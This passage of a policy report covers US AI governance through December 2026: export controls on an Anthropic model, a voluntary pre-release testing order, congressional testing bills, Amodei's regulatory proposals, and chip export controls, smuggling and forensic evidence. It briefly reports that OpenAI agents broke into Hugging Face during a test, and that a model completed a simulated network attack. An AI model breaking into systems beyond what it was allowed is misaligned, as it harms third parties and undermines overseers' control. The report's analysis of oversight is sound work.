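The order placed the same restrictions on Britain and France as on China. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called it a wake-up call and warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight", Bracy reports. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were using. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

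Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it yet. Organisations worried more about the precedent, because the US government could issue a similar order for a model they had used for years. Customers in the United States faced this risk too. Spencer Fane advised companies to plan for a replacement model and to specify in their contracts who pays if the government withdraws the model they use.

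The partial restoration on 26 June did little to help allies because the approved institutions were American. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over when its international partners could use Mythos 5.

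## Federal testing before release and the bills to make it compulsory, 2025 to December 2026

The Commerce Department used export law to act against Fable 5 in June 2026. No federal statute let officials require tests of an American model before release, or keep a dangerous one off the market. President Trump had set up a voluntary testing scheme ten days before the department acted, and by December members of both parties wanted Congress to make such tests compulsory.

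### From deregulation to Mythos Preview

Trump's first AI policies had moved away from regulation. He revoked President Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, then signed orders promoting AI education and exports and, in December, one against state AI laws, according to a list by the law firm Ropes & Gray. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Congress has never formally authorised the body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A commerce secretary could therefore probably shrink it without asking Congress.

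The administration's attitude changed in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June.

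A model that can find software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether they are defenders repairing the flaws or attackers using them to break in. Federal agencies, banks and hospitals run the affected systems, so the government now had a practical reason to want access before public release. It could also treat early access as cyber defence, which suited an administration opposed to AI regulation.

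In May 2026 CAISI signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House planned to announce a testing order on 21 May and had invited leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump called it off hours beforehand. He said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

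The Washington lobbying firm BGR says David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to outside partners, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump privately signed a version that allowed 30 days on 2 June. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* found it friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts, but BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought it was practically the same document.

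Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

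Suppose a developer wants to give a covered model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October. The government could have access from 1 September, because the 30 days end when these partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no minimum period between the two, so the developer could release the model publicly on 2 October, before the banks had repaired much.

The benchmarks cover only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered model if it were poor at hacking. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't comment on the threshold. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

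The order does not require developers to take part or to act on the results. Under section 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what agencies can do under that section, but does not bind Congress or remove agencies' powers under other laws. The export order on Fable 5 did not rely on this section.

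Companies also worried that a voluntary scheme would gradually become compulsory. Ropes & Gray expects developers that stay out to face informal pressure once their competitors join. It also advises companies to check how the government will protect their trade secrets before agreeing.

### The August framework and the September accord

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary scheme. A White House official said they finished on time and were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Because the break-in happened during a test, not after a release, a government review shortly before release might have come too late to prevent it.

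On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The auditor was new to federal policy, since the June order had no provision for checking a company's own procedures. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

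Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. If a company broke the accord, the government could criticize it publicly, or perhaps put pressure on it through contracts and export rules, but could not fine it for the breach.

### The main bills in Congress

Two days after the June order, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would put CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Large frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says auditors would check these developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. Its override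 of state laws also angered unions and consumer groups. Roll Call reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, contains the draft's part on frontier models and has four cosponsors from both parties. The bill came seven weeks after the draft, which the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology laws, lists a testing requirement among the bill's provisions.

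Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would do more to control releases. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to explain how they trained and tested the model and planned to deploy it. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

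| | June 2026 order | Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score on the NSA's classified cyber benchmarks | Being a "large frontier developer" | Release or substantial modification of a covered model |
| Tester | Government, with the NSA deciding which models are covered | Auditors, in the draft | NSA |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Audits twice a year, in the draft | 30 days, plus a possible 30 |
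| Power to block | None | Apparently none in the draft | Yes, unless the review is late |
| Penalty | None | Unclear | None in MeriTalk's summary |

The blocking entry for the draft is based on indirect evidence. Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic asked for a power to block releases, which went beyond anything then before Congress.

Another bill, proposed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, covers models already in use. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If the bypass had counted as an emergency, this power would have given officials a more direct way to stop Fable 5 than an export licence.

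### The American AI Security Act by date

If Congress passes the American AI Security Act and a developer gives the NSA access to a new model on 1 June 2027, the first 30 days would end on 1 July, and an extension would end on 31 July. If the NSA made recommendations, the developer would generally have to carry them out before release. In this example, that takes ten days.

| What the NSA does | Earliest release |
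|---|---|
| Finishes on 20 June with no recommendations | 20 June |
| Finishes on 1 July and recommends stronger cyber safeguards | 11 July |
| Extends the review, finishes on 25 July and recommends the same safeguards | 4 August |
| Extends the review and misses the deadline of 31 July | 1 August, with no added safeguards |

In the last case, the developer can release the model three days earlier than if the NSA had finished its work, and without the safeguards. The sponsors evidently wanted to stop a slow agency from holding up a product indefinitely. Under China's launch filing, by contrast, a service stays off the market until officials decide. The choice between the two rules depends on whether it is worse to delay a safe model or to release a dangerous one. A two-month delay costs money and a dangerous release could kill people, but most models an agency sees will probably be safe enough.

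The deadline therefore makes the NSA's staffing very important. Commenting on a similar proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that such a rule is only as strong as the tester's capacity to keep up with releases. That would be hard, since Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Commerce, which would write the detailed regulations, would also need to stop developers from using up the time before the deadline by answering questions slowly.

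Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is a good argument for cyber and weapons tests, which may depend on classified knowledge. It is weaker for loss of control, which doesn't appear in MeriTalk's account of the NSA's review. Because the review comes before release, it would also do little about dangers from models that a company is still testing or using only in-house.

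### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic had called for a compulsory system on 10 June, two days before the export order on its own models. Quartz (2026) reports that its framework would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which California's revenue test misses. Independent evaluators would test for four dangers: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The government could block a dangerous release, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

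On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed going further, arguing that developers and governments can make AI much safer or much more dangerous by how they act. He set out five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
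- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The government could block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. After training a model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on the next one. This would give researchers time to study the new model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

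Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies that comply with it liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He asked Congress to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. According to Infocom, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese remote access to data centres. He argues that a larger lead over China would make it easier for American developers to be careful.

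Anthropic has a clear interest in these policies. A law that made every frontier developer wait would keep Anthropic from losing ground through its own caution, and tighter export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, after a public offering that raised $81 billion. They rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain much of the rise.

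The company also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and will decide when the delay has achieved its purpose. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors can bring legal penalties, so there was probably some delay, but outsiders can't check how long it was.

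The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports and tests but doubts they would have much force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's S.B. 53 while keeping its own separate policy, and he expects that companies will be able to treat a federal report the same way. He also thinks developers have so far given embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. Both problems are practical reasons to give an agency the power to block a release, because a company can write a required report without becoming any safer.

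### The case against compulsory review

Delay is the most direct drawback. Amodei himself says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose most of its lead during a 60-day review if a competitor's model had already passed. Successive models can also be released less than 60 days apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Reviews of such models could overlap, but each would still take time. A delay also keeps a better model from people who would use it to repair software, though early access for trusted partners reduces this problem.

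Government review also creates a risk of leaks. Under the American AI Security Act, NSA officials would see unreleased models and learn how developers had trained them. A careless or disloyal official could pass that information to a competitor or a foreign government. The risk depends on how the testing is arranged. Testers who use a model on the developer's servers don't need their own copy of its weights, which could be stolen. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it could use any unknown software flaws that a model finds. A law would need to specify when the agency must report those flaws to the software's maker.

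Opponents have long suspected large developers of wanting rules that keep others out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar accusation about Amodei's November essay, arguing that rules written for developers with large legal teams would let those developers shape the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with power over the models.

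Anthropic's framework would impose no new duties on companies below its thresholds, which partly answers this objection. But a company growing towards the thresholds would face a large cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Le Pogam's second complaint is harder to dismiss after the Fable 5 order, so a law would also need to limit what officials can do.

Trump mainly argues that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a 60-day review would usually take up at least a sixth of their lead. But a developer can keep training its next model during a review before release, so its lead in the laboratory could stay the same. Amodei's waiting period would slow development more, because it would stop a developer from using a new model to speed up work on its successor. Whether the United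 States could stay ahead despite this delay depends partly on how well its chip controls work.

Some critics think such a review would fall far short. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

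### Votes in the new Congress

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress have mostly followed Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. According to a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group that favours strong AI rules, they will hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

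Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so if all Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans. That looks possible, because Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn are among the Republican senators who have pushed for action on AI. 80,000 Hours says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development.

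Overriding a veto is much harder because it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If no Democrats voted against the override, they would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. 80,000 Hours doubts that a strong bill could get those votes without another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face break-in, and a bill weak enough to get them might not achieve much.

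Like the Remote Access Security Act, the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats could also put smaller measures into bills that Trump would find hard to veto, such as those funding the government or the armed forces. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with money for CAISI, which would speed up testing but not require any developer to take part.

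## What the chip controls have achieved

The chip controls can be judged separately on whether they reduced China's computing power, whether that slowed progress in Chinese AI models, and what the controls cost. The evidence is clearest on computing power, although most estimates have wide margins of error.

### China's share of AI computing power

Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch based these shares on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Chips are counted by location, so those that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia count towards Malaysia's share.

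Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, which means dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100. An H20 counts as about 0.15. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models. It also ignores software, so it probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

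Part of the gap exists because American companies spend far more on data centres, but black-market prices suggest that the controls also contributed. In one reported case, chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million. Chinese buyers would hardly pay double if they could get enough chips legally. Since the summer of 2025, Chinese officials have added to the shortage by discouraging companies from buying the H20 and the H200.

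### Huawei's output and its limits

The controls would matter much less if Huawei could replace the missing Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice its 2025 total, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so in H100-equivalents Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% using Epoch's high estimate for Huawei and its low estimate for Nvidia.

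Epoch reached its estimate for Huawei by adding up the memory the company could obtain:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and about a third depend on foreign HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in 2025 that memory would be the bottleneck in 2026.

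The American government made that bottleneck looser than it needed to be. China built up a stock of 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. Samsung alone reportedly shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM control in December 2024 and its start. That is enough for about 860,000 chips at the same ratio, more than Epoch estimates Huawei produced in 2025.

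Huawei also depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of pieces that work is roughly:

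yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

When Huawei moved from the 910C chip to the 950, it reduced the size of each piece of silicon from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch thinks the likely reason was yield, the share of pieces that work. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the smaller pieces would work, compared with 26% of the larger ones.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published earlier by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and two million in 2026. Even with that output, Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. Epoch now believes that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025. Huawei has apparently done better than most outsiders expected, but it has not gained on Nvidia.

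### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power at the central estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

Epoch combined two methods. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000.

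The estimate from reported cases depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents in those cases reached China. The total would be about 190,000 if they were 80% of all smuggled chips, 600,000 if they were 25%, and 1.5 million if they were 10%. Epoch takes about 25% as its middle value, partly because investigators detect roughly that share of tax evasion and corporate fraud, though smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

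The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases, the Supermicro server case (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). The Megaspeed figure is the difference between what the company imported and what Nvidia counted at the company's sites, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, gave an earlier estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warned that these figures were probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS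 figure and Epoch's used much of CNAS's method for counting sellers.

Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could ordinary errors, since importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries often record where they were sent.

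### Prosecutions and seizures

The cases prosecutors have proved are much smaller. In October 2025 the Houston company Hao Global and its founder, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that they admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and that the scheme was funded with more than $50 million from China. Epoch counts only 1,776 of those chips as having reached China.

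The Supermicro case is the largest. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people over the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, according to Mint. The prosecutors did not charge the company, which said it was cooperating. They allege that an intermediary bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. However, Epoch AI points out that the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers as having arrived there. If the wider allegation is true, this one scheme moved about 80 times as many H100-equivalents as Hao Global did.

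Customs officers stop only small amounts of smuggled chips. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officers found 30 servers, worth about $12 million, declared as ordinary electronic goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials linked the same network to seizures of more than $25 million in at least five cases. Those seizures amount to less than 1% of the difference in the trade records.

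Chips are rarely easy to trace through documents either. The American non-profit C4ADS traced $13.4 million of controlled chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS also found Chinese universities buying Nvidia chips as part of larger equipment contracts, and chains of shell companies that hid the real buyer.

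### Rented chips and the Blackwell fingerprints

The smuggling estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about nine million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Renting a tenth of those would have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, by Epoch's central estimate. The BIS limit on such rentals took effect only on 19 November 2026.

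A week before that rule took effect, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published evidence that Chinese developers had used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. He examined the published weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group.

His method relies on the random values that software gives a model's weights at the start of training. The chip's processing units generate these values in turn from a number called a seed. The H100 has 132 of these units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. In a simplified case, the first unit of an H100 fills positions 1, 133 and 265, while the first unit of a B200 fills positions 1, 149 and 297. Some weights barely change in training, such as those for symbols that never appear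 in the training data, so part of the original pattern survives.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then checked the best matches against weights he had kept out of the search. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that a real B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek's V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none of the surviving rows. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

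An AMD chip with half its processing units switched off can produce the same layouts. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently, and the model's values matched Nvidia's. He could not rule it out for the other five models, but switching off half of each chip would be a strange way to set up a large cluster.

The study is strong evidence that these developers had access to Blackwell chips, or at least used starting weights that someone had created on them. It is weaker evidence that they trained the models on those chips, since a developer can create the starting weights on one machine and train on others. It doesn't show that anyone broke the law. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes a statement in the study that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located".

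Other allegations involve both smuggling and rental. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

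DePue estimates that the models' five training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. He assumed the models were trained on the same type of chip, and his group says it isn't confident in the figure. 12,000 Blackwells, at about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, equal 4% of the chips Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. So even very good enforcement might leave Chinese developers enough chips to train a few leading models. Enforcement would do more to limit the number of experiments they can run and customers they can serve.

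### What location checks could verify

One proposed remedy is to verify chips' locations with the response-time test that BIS suggested in the Diffusion Rule for some foreign data centres. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within five milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be in China.

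A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracts it could reply from anywhere. A disconnected chip won't reply at all, which doesn't prove smuggling but helps officials decide which sites to inspect. If the Supermicro allegations are true, regular checks would probably have shown, long before prosecutors brought charges, that the servers had left their declared location.

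Location checks can't identify a chip's user. A Malaysian data centre that rents all its chips to a company in Shenzhen would pass every check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for requiring providers to identify their customers, which would address this. The checks would also need servers near every major data centre, and would miss chips already in China unless their holders installed the software.

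Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on controlled chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved elsewhere or that someone had tampered with it. The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026, when Amodei asked Congress to add it to the annual defence bill.

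Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking and says that hidden controls in chips would create security flaws. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers won't install a voluntary tool, so it is of little use against them. A compulsory tool would give Chinese officials, who had already questioned Nvidia about tracking in the H20, another reason to keep American chips out. Nvidia would then lose legal sales to China, but this is a weak objection to checks on chips that Chinese companies are already barred from buying.

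### The gap between models

Chinese models are closer in capability to American ones than one would expect from the difference in computing power. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's measure. The UK AI Security Institute found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that trains with 2 × 10^25 operations is about 14 months behind one that uses 10^26. As of October 2026, the largest released Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25. If the measured gaps are right, Chinese developers make up for much of their compute disadvantage in other ways.

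One of those ways is distillation from stronger American models, which the chip controls do not prevent. Chinese developers also read the same research as everyone else and have strong reasons to save computing power. DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example of a model designed to save it.

Release dates can also mislead. A developer may have trained a model released today on chips it bought legally two years ago, so a new control has little effect until those chips become outdated. American developers also sometimes hold models back. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, as long as the whole gap that Epoch reports. The gap between laboratories may therefore be larger than the gap between their released models.

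The biggest obstacle to judging the controls is that nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done without them. With unlimited Nvidia chips, they might have caught up with American companies or even taken the lead. They might also have stayed a few months behind, because they would still have been copying methods that American companies found first. A gap of four months therefore doesn't show whether the controls slowed them down.

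Some more direct evidence suggests that the controls slowed Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. A shortage of chips for serving customers would help explain that gap, but so would lower prices in China.

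### Lost sales and Chinese self-reliance

Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its revenue. It then took the $4.5 billion loss on H20s and sold very few afterwards. The full cost is hard to calculate. When Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, a chip it doesn't sell in China usually goes to another customer, so lost sales in China can greatly exceed lost revenue overall. Beijing's own resistance to American chips also caused some of the losses since mid-2025.

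The controls may harm American security by building up Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that they spurred China's chip industry. Some Chinese developers train on domestic chips. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own chips for one family of models, and Ant Group reported performance close to that of Nvidia's H800, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

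So far, however, these are exceptions. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unreliable software as well as limited production. Ant seems to have gone back to Nvidia, since one of its newer models is among the six with a Blackwell fingerprint.

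### Nvidia's argument and the defenders' reply

Nvidia's case is strongest as an argument about the long term. Chinese developers can already get enough Nvidia chips to train good models, so the controls don't keep dangerous abilities out of China. Instead, they give Huawei and its suppliers the protected market that critics have warned about since the first rule. Once Chinese chips are good enough, the United States will have lost both the Chinese market and its power to cut off China's chip supply.

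The forensic study and the narrow gap between models support the claim about access. Huawei also shows signs of progress. It said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei already has more potential customers than it can serve, because it can't get enough memory or advanced manufacturing capacity. They argue that selling Nvidia chips to China therefore adds to the country's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei whatever the United States sells. Chinese officials did this in 2025, when they ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

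The evidence favours defenders of the controls until at least 2030. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then, even if Huawei meets its own targets. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should also grow from nearly three times to nine times by 2028, which offsets much of Huawei's progress on memory. Legal imports could change the balance faster. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million H200-class chips. A million H200s would provide more computing power than all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

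Nvidia's long-term warning may still prove right. Huawei plans to stack layers of processing silicon in its AI chips from 2030, which would make it less dependent on machines it can't buy. But whether the warning proves right depends mainly on whether Chinese chipmakers can get good enough equipment and memory. Controls on equipment and memory slow Huawei directly, while the ban on selling Nvidia's chips limits China's computing power but also gives Huawei more customers. Someone who accepts Nvidia's argument against the sales ban could therefore still support strict controls on equipment and memory.

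## What assessments before release find and miss

A risk assessment helps a government only if it reveals something officials can act on in time. Tests of hacking ability come closest to meeting this standard, because testers can give a model a network to attack and see whether it gets in.

### Britain's tests of network attacks

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended, simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May a newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

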